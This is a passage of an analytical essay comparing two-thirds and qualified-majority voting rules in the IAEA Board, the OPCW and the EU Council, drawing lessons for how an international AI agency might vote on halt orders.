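The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the 2026 resolutions, present them as ordinary enforcement. The American ambassador, speaking for all four, said the September resolution was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional", the Arms Control Association reported. The IAEA estimated that before the strikes of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to verify what happened to it because Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites. If the Board ignored this, other governments might conclude that they could shut out inspectors with few consequences.

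In a joint statement in September, Iran, Russia and China argued that reporting Iran had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Iran's ambassador said that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". After the June 2026 vote, according to Iran Daily, Iran's mission complained that "warmongers" were using the agency and that it had failed even to express concern about attacks on facilities under its safeguards.

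This objection has some force, because the United States had helped to bomb the sites and then co-sponsored the resolutions demanding access to them. But it applies more to the demands made after the strikes than to the finding of June 2025. The uranium traces behind that finding were discovered years earlier, so the attacks do not explain Iran's failure to account for them. Some governments saw fault on both sides. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan abstained in June 2025 because it wanted a negotiated solution, and that its officials privately criticised Iran for a lack of transparency and Western governments for reviving settled disputes.

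The Board could also be right about Iran and still apply its rules selectively. Rauf wrote that pressure had stopped a draft non-compliance resolution about another state's undeclared nuclear activities. No voting threshold can correct this bias, because members never vote on a draft that nobody puts forward. Something similar seems to have happened in the General Conference in September 2025, when Iran withdrew a draft resolution at the last minute. According to BASIC, a British research group, Western diplomats said the United States had lobbied hard against the draft and had reportedly threatened to cut its contributions to the agency.

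Iran has lobbied too. Before a vote on a resolution in November 2024, its foreign minister called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan to warn against it, as Iran International reported. Abstentions do not count as votes against, so Iran needed hesitant governments to vote no. The resolution passed with 19 in favour, 3 against and 12 abstaining.

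Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States soon joined in. The resolution authorised no force, and an air campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. The finding may still have affected the timing or made the attack easier to justify. Similarly, if an AI agency's board found that a company was hiding a dangerous model, a rival government might cite the finding to justify sabotage that the board had never discussed. A higher voting threshold would make such findings rarer, but would not control what governments did with them.

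### Electing a Director General by two-thirds

The Board has had more trouble with the two-thirds rule for appointing its Director General. In March 2009 it met for two days to choose a successor to ElBaradei. The main candidates were Yukiya Amano of Japan, backed by the United States, and Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, backed by developing countries. Neither won two-thirds, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear watchdog agency fails to elect new chief* reported. With all 35 members voting, 12 were enough to block a candidate. Western governments wanted the agency to concentrate on whether states such as Iran were meeting their obligations, while developing countries wanted more pressure on nuclear powers to disarm and more help in obtaining nuclear technology.

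The Board's chair cleared the list and reopened nominations for four weeks. Several possible compromise candidates came up, including a former president of Mexico and the head of the chemical weapons agency. But Amano and Minty were both still candidates when the Board voted again in July, and Amano won 23 to 11 with one abstention. The abstention decided the result because it reduced the number of votes counted from 35 to 34, which lowered the two-thirds threshold from 24 to 23.

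The two-thirds rule did not produce a director general whom both camps accepted, though in principle it should favour such a candidate. *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs, 2010) found that the two camps still distrusted each other a year later, and that Iran, with support from other developing countries, was openly challenging Amano's leadership. The deadlock did little harm because ElBaradei's term ran until the end of November 2009, so the agency still had a head while the Board argued. If the post had been vacant, the 12 governments needed to block a candidate could have kept it empty.

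## How does the two-thirds rule work in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council?

The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needs the support of two-thirds of all its members for almost every substantive decision. Only one of the IAEA Board's six main votes on Iran had the support of two-thirds of all Board members.

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states meet once a year in a plenary, the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference elects 41 of them to an Executive Council for two-year terms. The Council oversees the inspectors, deals with suspected violations and prepares the budget.

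### Two ways of counting two-thirds

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the Executive Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. That means 28 of 41 however many attend, so 14 members can block a decision by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Procedural questions need a simple majority of all members, which is 21. If members dispute whether a question is substantive, it counts as substantive unless two-thirds of the Council decide otherwise, so a simple majority cannot avoid the higher threshold by calling the question procedural. The main exception is the challenge inspection, which one state party can demand of another at short notice. The OPCW explains that such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it.

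The Conference must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, tries to bring the two sides together and reports back. If they still disagree, the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, counting only yes and no votes. The delay gives objectors one more chance to bargain without letting them stall for long.

The difference in counting also matters when a member loses its vote over unpaid contributions, under the same two-year rule as at the IAEA. The Conference no longer counts that member, so slightly fewer yes votes are needed. The Council still counts it as one of the 41, so losing its vote has the same effect as voting no.

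### How contested decisions moved to the Conference

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the Council approved by consensus a plan to destroy its declared weapons. Chemical attacks continued, and a joint inquiry by the OPCW and the UN later blamed Syrian government forces for three of them and the Islamic State for another. On 11 November 2016 the Council voted to condemn both. The vote was 28 in favour and 4 against, with 9 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by Zaman al-Wasl and based on a source in the closed meeting.

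The decision passed with 28 yes votes, the minimum required. If one supporter had abstained, it would have failed even though only four members opposed it. Under the Conference's rule, 22 yes votes would have been enough.

A year later Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint inquiry. The OPCW's own investigators could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but had no mandate to say who. Eleven governments, including Britain, France and the United States, asked for a special session of the Conference to give them that mandate. Any member can call such a session with the support of a third of the membership, and it must open within 30 days. Sixty-five governments can therefore bring a matter to the Conference even if 14 Council members would block it.

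In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to give the OPCW power to attribute blame for chemical attacks in Syria (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). The sponsors probably chose the Conference partly because the 2016 result had been narrow. The Conference is also the OPCW's highest body, so it was a natural place to decide on a new mandate.

The 2019 budget included money for this work. In the Council's vote in October 2018, 27 members supported the budget, 5 opposed it and 8 abstained, so it fell one vote short. The abstentions and the one member missing from the tally counted toward the 14 needed to block it, just as the votes against did. A rival Russian draft won only 6 votes. But the Council only submits the budget to the Conference, which adopts it. In November the Conference rejected three sets of amendments from Iran and Russia and passed the budget by 99 to 27.

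The strict Council threshold therefore gave little protection against decisions that the Conference could make itself. The same would be true of an AI agency that required a two-thirds vote of all board members but let a plenary decide the same questions under a looser rule. A government worried about abusive halt orders would need to check both voting rules and who could convene the plenary.

Bringing a proposal to suspend a member's rights to the Conference was harder. Under Article XII of the Convention, the Conference can suspend those rights on the Council's recommendation if the member has failed to do what the Council asked by a set date. In April 2020, the OPCW's new investigation team reported that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The Council responded in July by voting to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind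 them (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*). That decision needed at least 28 votes in favour, so 14 members could have stopped the process there.

After Syria missed the deadline, the Conference voted on 21 April 2021 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. According to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021), this was the first such suspension in the organisation's history and followed failed talks on a consensus text.

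| Date | Body | Decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Council | Condemn attacks in Syria | 28 | 4 | 9 | 28 |
| June 2018 | Conference | Attribute blame for attacks | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 |
| October 2018 | Council | Budget for 2019 (failed) | 27 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| November 2018 | Conference | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | 84 |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 |
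| October 2023 | Council | Budget for 2024–25 | 34 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| November 2023 | Conference | Budget for 2024–25 | 98 | 8 | 21 | 71 |
| November 2023 | Conference | Restrict sensitive exports to Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 | 53 |

All three Conference decisions on Syria passed only because the two-thirds rule does not count abstentions. With abstainers included, the yes votes made up 62% of the total in June 2018, 64% in April 2021 and 56% in November 2023. Under the Conference's rule, 29 of the 34 abstainers would have had to vote no to defeat the April 2021 suspension.

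The Council's rule would be almost unworkable in the Conference. Two-thirds of all 193 members is 129, and only 136 took part in the vote on suspension, so eight opponents or abstainers could have defeated it. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on a blog about chemical and biological weapons, points out that Council members keep permanent missions in The Hague, while many other governments do not. A threshold based on the whole membership is practical for a small board that always attends, but in a large plenary, absences alone could block a decision.

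### The charge of Western politicisation

The governments that lost these votes objected partly on legal grounds. After the June 2018 decision, Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attributing blame was part of that power. Iran said the Convention gave the Director-General and staff no right to assign responsibility. Opponents thought giving them that right required a formal amendment to the treaty.

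The legal objection deserves more weight than complaints about motives. If two-thirds of the governments voting can give an agency new powers, a state may become subject to powers that did not exist when it joined. But the Chemical Weapons Convention authorises the Conference to consider any matter within the treaty's scope, including the powers of the staff, and requires it to review members' compliance. Reviewing compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons would be difficult without asking who had used them. I think the supporters had the better argument, although the treaty's text does not mention attribution.

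The other charge was that Western governments were using the OPCW against an enemy. Syria said the sponsors of the 2018 decision had obtained it by "threat and intimidation". In 2021 Russia's ambassador to the UN said of Western policy on Syria that "it is all about regime change". *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), published by FDD, an American think tank that favours suspending Russia too, presents the same record as a success. In its account, Russia and a small group of allies tried to shield Syria but failed because the rules let a strong majority overcome obstruction.

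The votes by region do not fit either account perfectly. In 2021, yes votes outnumbered no votes in all five regional groups, by 11 to 1 in Africa and 14 to 2 in Latin America and the Caribbean. But 16 African members abstained and 24 took no part, so The Trench overstated the result when it concluded that a majority in every group backed the suspension. More than half of the yes votes, 46 of 87, came from the Eastern European group and the group of Western European and other states, which together have 52 members. Those 46 votes would have outvoted the 15 opponents even if every other supporter had abstained, but 41 governments from the other three groups also voted yes.

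Opposition also shrank as evidence accumulated. Of the 24 governments that had voted no in 2018, eight, including India and South Africa, abstained in 2021, and two voted yes. No government moved from yes to no.

The strongest evidence against the charge came after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. In October 2025, the new government co-sponsored a Council decision on destroying any remaining chemical weapons. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists a paper that the new government had submitted by March 2026 on destroying the Assad regime's weapons and production facilities. The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but its actions support the majority's suspicion that Syria had hidden part of its programme.

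The two-thirds rule did not stop a large majority from acting on an accusation that was very probably true, which is little evidence that it would stop a false one. The rule's defenders would find it harder to explain the Conference's dismissal of the OPCW's first Director-General in 2002, when votes were counted the same way.

The Trench warned in 2021 that developing countries might stop taking sides if they came to see these votes as a contest between East and West. In November 2023 the Conference recommended restrictions on exports that could help Syria's weapons programme. Only 69 governments voted yes, a little over a third of the OPCW's members, but that was enough to pass the decision. Another 45 abstained, which according to FDD was the most abstentions in any recorded OPCW vote up to then. Some may have abstained because export controls are more burdensome than a condemnation.

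### Russia loses its seat

Russia had always had a seat on the Council until it lost an election in November 2023. Eastern Europe has five of the 41 seats. A regional group usually agrees on as many candidates as it has vacancies, and the Conference then elects them without a vote. If there are more candidates than vacancies, all members of the Conference choose among them by secret ballot.

In 2023 Russia received 65 votes for a seat on the Executive Council, one short of the 66 it needed, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania took the three available seats. Russia's total fell to 56 in 2024 and 51 in November 2025. The winners in 2025 were Slovenia with 122 votes, Slovakia with 107 and Ukraine with 99, according to Krychkovska's *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025).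 On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to figures from Ukraine's foreign minister in Ukrinform's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026).

Russia can reasonably argue that denying it a Council seat departs from the original bargain. The Convention says that, as a rule, one of the Eastern European seats should go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry, which is very likely Russia. It also says that governments in the region should designate their own members. But "as a rule" is weaker than a guarantee, and many governments had a strong reason to vote against Russia. They accuse it of using banned chemicals in Ukraine, and if they are right, electing it would put a violator on the body that judges violations.

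Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, made a broader complaint after the 2026 vote. He said that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, according to the Russian state media report *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Telyashev, 2026). On a 41-member council, that means at least 14 seats, enough to block a two-thirds majority. But if Tarabrin meant Western states and their Eastern European allies, they already had 14 seats when Russia was a member. Western Europe and its partners have ten, and in 2023 NATO members held all the Eastern European seats except Russia's.

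Russia's loss of its seat changes the voting arithmetic only slightly, since sponsors still need 28 votes. Russia attends as an observer and can speak and reply to accusations, but it can no longer vote or trade its vote for concessions. Its 2023 result suggests that election takes only a simple majority, since 66 is a bare majority of 130 votes. A simple majority of the Conference can therefore keep a government off the Council, which needs two-thirds to act. Regional quotas limit this power, because the Conference cannot fill African or Asian seats with European governments.

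The OPCW has been much more cautious about penalising Russia than about excluding it from the Council. FDD wrote in 2024 that Western governments seemed to fear defections if they put measures aimed directly at Russia to a vote. If so, the two-thirds threshold was preventing decisions in a way that voting records don't show. In March 2026 five European governments chose a milder procedure, in which the Council forwards a request for clarification to the accused state without a vote. Russia had answered a similar request in 2021, about the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, with more than 200 pages of denials, and no penalties followed.

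### The return to consensus

In October 2025 the Council agreed on the 2026–27 budget without a vote. *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (German Permanent Representation to the OPCW, 2025) describes this as the first budget consensus since 2018. The Conference adopted the budget in November, also by consensus (OPCW, *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2025).

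Russia still disagreed, but it "dissociated" itself from the consensus, putting its disagreement on record without formally objecting. This lets a government avoid endorsing a decision without forcing a vote.

Russia's absence from the Council only partly explains the change. China and Iran, which had joined Russia in opposing the previous budget, still had Council votes. Russia also kept its vote in the Conference, where it could have blocked consensus. It probably saw little to gain from doing so, because opposition to the budget in the Conference had fallen from 27 votes in 2018 to 8 in 2023. The change of government in Syria had also ended much of the original dispute.

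The Council also returned to consensus on Syria. China and Iran dissociated themselves from the October 2025 decision on destroying Syria's remaining weapons, according to OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025), but neither forced a vote. The 2021 decision had suspended Syria's rights until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every required measure, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). In November 2025 the Conference let the Council decide whether to restore them based on Syria's progress so far. Brazil proposed amendments, withdrew them and dissociated itself from the result. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, and DW reported that 67 states had co-sponsored the decision.

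The Council also avoided a deadlock like the IAEA Board's in 2009 over choosing its Director General. Eleven candidates wanted to lead the OPCW from July 2026. The Council held ten informal straw polls between 15 September and 9 October 2025, and candidates withdrew as their prospects became clear, until only Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland remained. The Council then recommended her without a formal vote. The straw polls let members see who could win before anyone had to block a candidate publicly.

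In all these cases, opponents knew that the others could vote if consensus failed. The OPCW has done worse where its members insist on consensus. Its five-yearly conferences to review the Convention ended without an agreed final document in both 2018 and 2023. FDD says that members can adopt such a document only by consensus, so a single state can block it. Article VIII sets no separate voting rule for these conferences, so the requirement appears to come from practice rather than from the treaty. In 2023 Russia, China, Iran, Syria, Cuba and a few others rejected language about Russian and Syrian violations. They were far too few to block a Conference decision under the two-thirds rule.

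## How did the European Union replace national vetoes with qualified majority voting?

In 1966 the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, fell into a habit of deciding by consensus, as the OPCW's review conferences do, and the habit lasted about twenty years. Its founding treaty, signed by six governments in Rome in 1957, provided for majority voting in the Council, where national ministers adopt European laws, but France later refused to be outvoted on anything it considered vital.

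### The boycott of 1965 and the informal veto

The Treaty of Rome gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. France could not block such a proposal alone, since the other five members had 13 votes between them. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on a Commission proposal, because the other countries' votes were all even numbers and could not add up to 11. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) describes this as the finding that started modern research on voting power in the EU.

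Majority voting was due to extend to farm policy and several other areas in January 1966. At the end of June 1965, after a dispute over how to pay for farm subsidies, President Charles de Gaulle told French ministers and diplomats to boycott the Community, according to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*. De Gaulle wanted cooperation between sovereign nations, and the boycott was as much about who would rule the Community as about farm money. The other five members could carry on with routine business during the seven-month boycott, but a common market without France was worth much less to them.

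The Luxembourg Compromise of January 1966 ended the boycott. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, the six members promised to try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution everyone could accept when a majority could decide but a member's "very important interests" were at stake. France added that in such cases the discussion must continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, so the communiqué noted that the governments disagreed about what should happen if they failed to reach agreement. A British minister later told Parliament that the compromise was a practical understanding and had not formally changed the treaties (Hansard, 1974).

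The Luxembourg Compromise worked as a veto in practice. Nobody had defined a "very important interest", so each government decided for itself when it had one at stake, and the others went along partly because they might want the same protection later. Ministers also stopped voting on many matters that were clearly not vital.

The informal veto lasted only as long as the other governments chose to honour it. In May 1982 Britain invoked the compromise to block an increase in farm prices, hoping to win a cut in its payments to the Community budget. The others outvoted it. Several argued that the interest Britain was defending concerned the budget and had nothing to do with the proposal.

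### Majority voting for the single market

In 1985 the Commission listed about 300 laws that the Community would have to pass to remove trade barriers between its members. If every government could have vetoed every law, the programme would probably have failed, because almost any of them would hurt an industry somewhere. The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in 1987, therefore moved most single-market laws to qualified majority voting. Each government accepted that it would lose some votes in return for a package it wanted as a whole.

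By the end of 1986 the ministers had already taken more than 100 decisions by qualified majority, many of them on the single market, as König and Bräuninger (1998) note. Until 1987, a sympathetic chair could protect an objector by never calling a vote. That year the Council changed its rules of procedure so that a simple majority of its members could demand one.

The treaty still required unanimity for decisions on taxation, the free movement of people and employees' rights. Governments would accept being outvoted on safety rules for toys or machinery, but not on matters that affected their own tax revenue.

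In 1994, when the EU was about to admit new members, governments disagreed over how many votes should be enough to block a proposal. The threshold was 23 with 12 member states and would rise to 26 with 15, but Britain and Spain wanted to keep it at 23. At Ioannina in Greece, the governments agreed that if opponents had between 23 and 25 votes, the Council would spend a reasonable time looking for a solution that could win at least 65 votes, three more than the treaty required. This gave opponents who fell just short of a blocking minority more time and some bargaining power, but not a veto.

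The Lisbon Treaty revived a version of this compromise, which still exists. Since April 2017, opponents have been able to use it if they make up at least 55% of a blocking minority, counted by states or by population, according to CVCE's comparison of the treaties. Eight states can therefore ask for more discussion, and so can any group with a little over 19% of the EU's population, such as Germany and Austria. The OPCW's Conference gives objectors 24 hours, but the EU's "a reasonable time" has no fixed end. An open-ended delay would be dangerous in a body that had to stop a training run.

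### From Nice to Lisbon

The voting weights needed revising each time the EU grew, and each revision set governments against one another. In December 2000 their leaders met in Nice to negotiate the weights for a union of 27. Germany, with about 82 million people, got 29 votes, the same as France, Britain and Italy, with about 60 million each. Spain and Poland, with about 40 million each, got 27. To pass, a proposal then needed about 74% of the weighted votes, a majority of the states and, if any member asked for a check, the support of states with 62% of the population.

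Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, pointed out that the leaders' final text gave two contradictory thresholds for the first test, a few pages apart. One was 258 votes out of 345, and the other worked out at 255. The EU later adopted 255.

Several researchers have applied Coleman's measure of a body's power to act, which is the share of all possible yes-or-no splits among members that would pass a proposal. Twenty-seven members can split in about 134 million ways. In VoxEU's *Pandora's Ballot Box*, the economists Richard Baldwin and Mika Widgrén tracked the measure from the original six members to the Lisbon rules, which were then still part of a failed draft constitution. Kirsch and Langner (2008) made the same comparison with newer population figures in *Invariably Suboptimal*.

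| Rule | Members | Splits in which a proposal passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Rome | 6 | 21.9% | VoxEU |
| Weights before Nice | 15 | 7.8% | VoxEU |
| Nice, 258 votes | 27 | 1.7% | Felsenthal and Machover |
| Nice, 255 votes | 27 | 2.0% | Kirsch and Langner |
| Lisbon, with Britain | 27 | 12.8% | Kirsch and Langner |
| Lisbon, without Britain | 27 | 13.2% | Petróczy and Csató |

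Baldwin and Widgrén's chart gives 2.8% for Nice. This is probably an error, since their text counts about 2.7 million winning splits out of 134 million, which is 2.0%. By the same count, the second and third tests made almost no difference, because only 23 of the 2.7 million splits that met the threshold for weighted votes failed either one.

Fears that the Nice rules would paralyse the EU came largely from studies like these, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Is the Double Majority Really Double?*. But the Council worked under those rules from 2004 to 2014 and kept passing major laws, including ones on chemicals and greenhouse gases. A two-thirds rule on a 35-member board also scores about 2%, so the board could still act if its members bargain as ministers do.

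The Lisbon Treaty replaced the negotiated weights with a double majority of states and population. An early draft required only half the states and 60% of the population. Spain vetoed the idea in 2003, and the governments raised the thresholds to 55% and 65% before everyone agreed. Spain and Poland still ended up with a smaller share of the voting power. Baldwin and Widgrén attribute their consent to the fact that more combinations of countries could pass a proposal, which gave every country more chances to cast a decisive vote even if its share fell.

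Poland tried again in 2007, proposing weights based on the square root of each country's population. In a country of N people, the chance that one citizen's vote decides a national election is roughly proportional to one over the square root of N. If each country's power in the Council grows with the square root of N, the two effects cancel and every citizen has the same influence. Germany would have had about three times the voting weight of Hungary instead of eight times. Kirsch and Langner found that about 16% of splits would have passed under this system, slightly more than under Lisbon. The other leaders rejected Poland's proposal.

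### How the Council votes today

The Lisbon rule took effect in November 2014, although any state could still insist on the Nice rules until March 2017. About 80% of EU legislation passes under the Lisbon rule, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. A proposal from the Commission or from the High Representative, who runs EU foreign policy, needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and an abstention counts as a vote against.

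A real vote shows how the two tests interact. In 2025 the Council adopted a decision on how an energy investment treaty applies inside the EU, with Hungary against and France, Czechia, Austria and Malta abstaining, as a summary by the Council of the European Union (2025) records. Petróczy and Csató list the population shares that the EU adopted in December 2022, which give this result:

| Position | States | Share of EU population |
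|---|---|---|
| In favour | 22 | 78.2% |
| Abstained | 4 | 19.6% |
| Against | 1 | 2.2% |

The proposal passed both tests easily. If Germany, with 18.6% of the population, had also abstained, support would have fallen to 59.6% and the proposal would have failed, even with 21 states in favour and only one against. At the IAEA or in the OPCW's Conference, where abstentions do not count, a 21 to 1 vote would have passed by a wide margin.

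At least four states must join to block a proposal on population grounds. Germany, France and Italy have 47% of the EU's population, but a law passes if only those three oppose it and fails if Malta, with 0.12%, joins them. Any 13 states can also block a proposal by denying it the required 15 supporters, so the 13 smallest can do this together with less than 10% of the population.

If a worldwide AI agency copied the population test, China and India would have great weight. Each has about a sixth of the world's people, so together they would be at or very close to the 35% needed to block an order. The four-state minimum would keep them from blocking one by themselves, but they would need only two more governments. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would have little power under the population test.

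If neither the Commission nor the High Representative made the proposal, it needs the support of 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, still with 65% of the population. The Commission is supposed to act for the EU as a whole, so its proposals have already been checked once against the general interest. An AI agency could similarly set a lower threshold for halt orders that its inspectors request than for those that a rival government proposes. This would make it harder for a rival to pass a halt order on a pretext without slowing down requests based on inspections, provided that governments did not control the inspectors.

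In 2023, a Franco-German group of experts recommended wider use of majority voting and proposed changing both thresholds to 60%. Petróczy and Csató calculated that this change would raise the number of states needed to 17 and cut the share of winning splits from 13.2% to 8.4%. It would reassure small states but make decisions harder. Requiring 14 states with 61% of the population would instead raise the share to 20.8%, and no country would lose more than about 2% of its present voting power.

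### Why ministers seldom vote no

Most of the Council's decisions still pass without any vote against. *The State of Consensus in the EU* (von Ondarza and Stürzer, 2024) analysed public votes since 2010 and found that governments look for consensus even when a majority would be enough, and almost never outvote a large group. Hungary and Poland were in the minority most often.

As at the IAEA and the OPCW, the possibility of a vote encourages agreement. A government that expects to lose usually trades its support for an exemption or a longer deadline. The other governments have reason to make these concessions, because they will need its vote on something else and because every national government has to carry out the law afterwards. The Commission also has a lot of influence over these deals, because the ministers must act unanimously to adopt any amendment to its proposal that it opposes.

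According to EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026), which covers votes from 2009 to 2025, unanimous decisions have become somewhat less common, and Britain's departure did not reverse the trend. Unanimity recovered for a time during the Covid pandemic and the first phase of the war in Ukraine, then fell again. A fairly small group of governments accounts for much of the dissent.

Voting records probably exaggerate how much ministers agree. *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, by Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, describes a database of 1,635 public votes. It covers mainly final votes on laws and leaves out votes on sanctions and on most negotiating positions. It counts a decision as consensual even if some states abstained, although abstentions had the same effect as votes against. A proposal facing a blocking minority may never reach a vote, so its failure does not appear in the voting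 records. This happened in October 2025, when Denmark, which then chaired the Council, cancelled a vote on a proposal to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse because Germany refused to support it.

### The refugees nobody would take

In September 2015 the Council outvoted four governments on a matter they considered vital. More than a million people reached Europe by sea that year, most through Greece and Italy. Ministers decided by qualified majority to move 120,000 asylum seekers to other EU countries, with a quota for each. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained. The four had about a tenth of the population of the states taking part, far too little to block the decision.

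Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017. Hungary took nobody, and Czechia stopped after accepting 12 people. This scheme and a smaller, earlier one together aimed to move 160,000 people, but governments moved about 35,000. The Court ruled in April 2020 that Hungary, Poland and Czechia had broken EU law, more than two years after the scheme had ended.

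In Maggi and Morelli's model, outvoted governments disobey when the stakes are high enough. Hungary and Czechia fit this prediction well, but Romania and Poland do not. Romania had voted no and still took several hundred people. Poland had voted yes, but it elected a new government a month later and took nobody, so even a unanimity rule would not have secured its compliance. The model leaves out the possibility that an election will change a government before it has carried out what it voted for.

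EU governments became more careful about imposing refugee quotas. When they adopted new asylum laws in 2024, again by qualified majority and with Hungary and Poland opposed, they let each country choose among taking people in, paying money and sending other help. The majority kept its power to decide but gave the losing side a way to comply that it might tolerate. An AI agency that required testing could similarly let a government choose which approved laboratory examined its companies' models, though a halt order would leave much less room for choice.

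The EU also has stronger means of enforcement than most international bodies could have. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum, and the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. Even so, Hungary kept its asylum rules for a long time, while remaining in the EU. An AI agency with no court, no substantial funding to withhold and no common market would find it harder to enforce a decision against a state that refused to stop a training run.

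### Where one government can still say no

Foreign policy, taxation, the EU's long-term budget and the admission of new members still require unanimity. The Nice Treaty moved 27 provisions wholly or partly to majority voting, but governments refused to include taxation and social policy, according to a glossary by the Luxembourg Presidency of the EU. SWP, a German research institute, reports that the Commission's later attempts to extend majority voting also failed.

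Michal Ovádek, a political scientist at University College London, counted 48 vetoes from mid-2011 to March 2026. Hungary cast 21 of them and Poland, in second place, cast 7 (Euronews, 2026). Hungary began vetoing much more often after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In an earlier count, Ovádek (2025) found that 9 of Hungary's 18 vetoes to that point had come since October 2023. He thought completed vetoes were only a small part of the problem, because Hungary also won concessions by threatening to veto.

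Until December 2022, for example, Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies while the EU held back some of Hungary's funds over corruption and the rule of law. In a deal that month, Hungary dropped both vetoes and the other governments reduced the amount they were freezing from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. Hungary's dispute over its funds was unrelated to the tax, just as Britain's budget dispute in 1982 was unrelated to farm prices. But the other governments could outvote Britain, whereas they had to bargain with Hungary because the treaty gave it a real veto.

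A veto does less harm when the other states can act without the objector. When Hungary refused to endorse a statement backing Ukraine at a summit in June 2025, the European Council published it as a text supported by 26 of the 27 states, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Hungary blocks EU statement backing Ukraine's accession talks at Brussels summit*. In December 2023, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could open membership talks with Ukraine. The Finnish research institute FIIA cites this as evidence that firm pressure could make Hungary back down. But the Commission had released about €10 billion of Hungary's frozen funds the day before, so Orbán may equally have left because of the money. Such workarounds cannot be used for sanctions, because all 27 states must give them legal force together.

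The treaty allows the EU to suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously breaches its democratic values, but every other member must first agree that the breach exists, so one ally is enough to protect the accused. Hungary and Poland protected each other this way for years. By contrast, the OPCW needed only two-thirds of the votes cast to suspend Syria.

### Moving Russia's assets beyond the veto

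In December 2025 the EU used qualified majority voting to prevent Hungary from vetoing the continued freeze on Russian assets. The EU had immobilised about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it held by Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium. All 27 states had to renew the sanctions that froze the money every six months, so any one of them could have released it by refusing. On 12 December the Council instead banned the return of the assets under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it respond to serious economic difficulties by qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban.

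Under the sanctions, the assets would be released unless every member state agreed to keep holding them. The decision reversed that default, so the assets are now held unless the Council votes to release them, and a blocking minority can prevent their release. Hungary could no longer use its veto to end the freeze, even though the treaties had not changed.

Orbán said that the others were breaking EU law to avoid the unanimity requirement. His complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because Article 122 allows measures suited to the economic situation, such as a shortage of energy, whereas immobilising a hostile state's reserves looks much like foreign policy. The Commission replied that returning so much money to Russia would prolong the war and badly damage Europe's economy. That is plausible, but a majority could describe many foreign policy decisions in similar terms. Governments that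 can choose between a legal basis with a veto and one without will be tempted to choose whichever gives them the result they want.

An AI agency's charter would have the same problem if it required near-unanimity to seize a company's model but only a majority for emergency safety measures, because supporters of a seizure would call it an emergency. In the EU, a state that thinks the Council has used the wrong legal basis can ask the Court of Justice to annul the decision. When members of the OPCW's Council dispute whether a question is substantive, the Council treats it as substantive unless two-thirds of its members decide otherwise. Without such a court or rule, the majority could choose which voting threshold applied.

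### After Hungary's election

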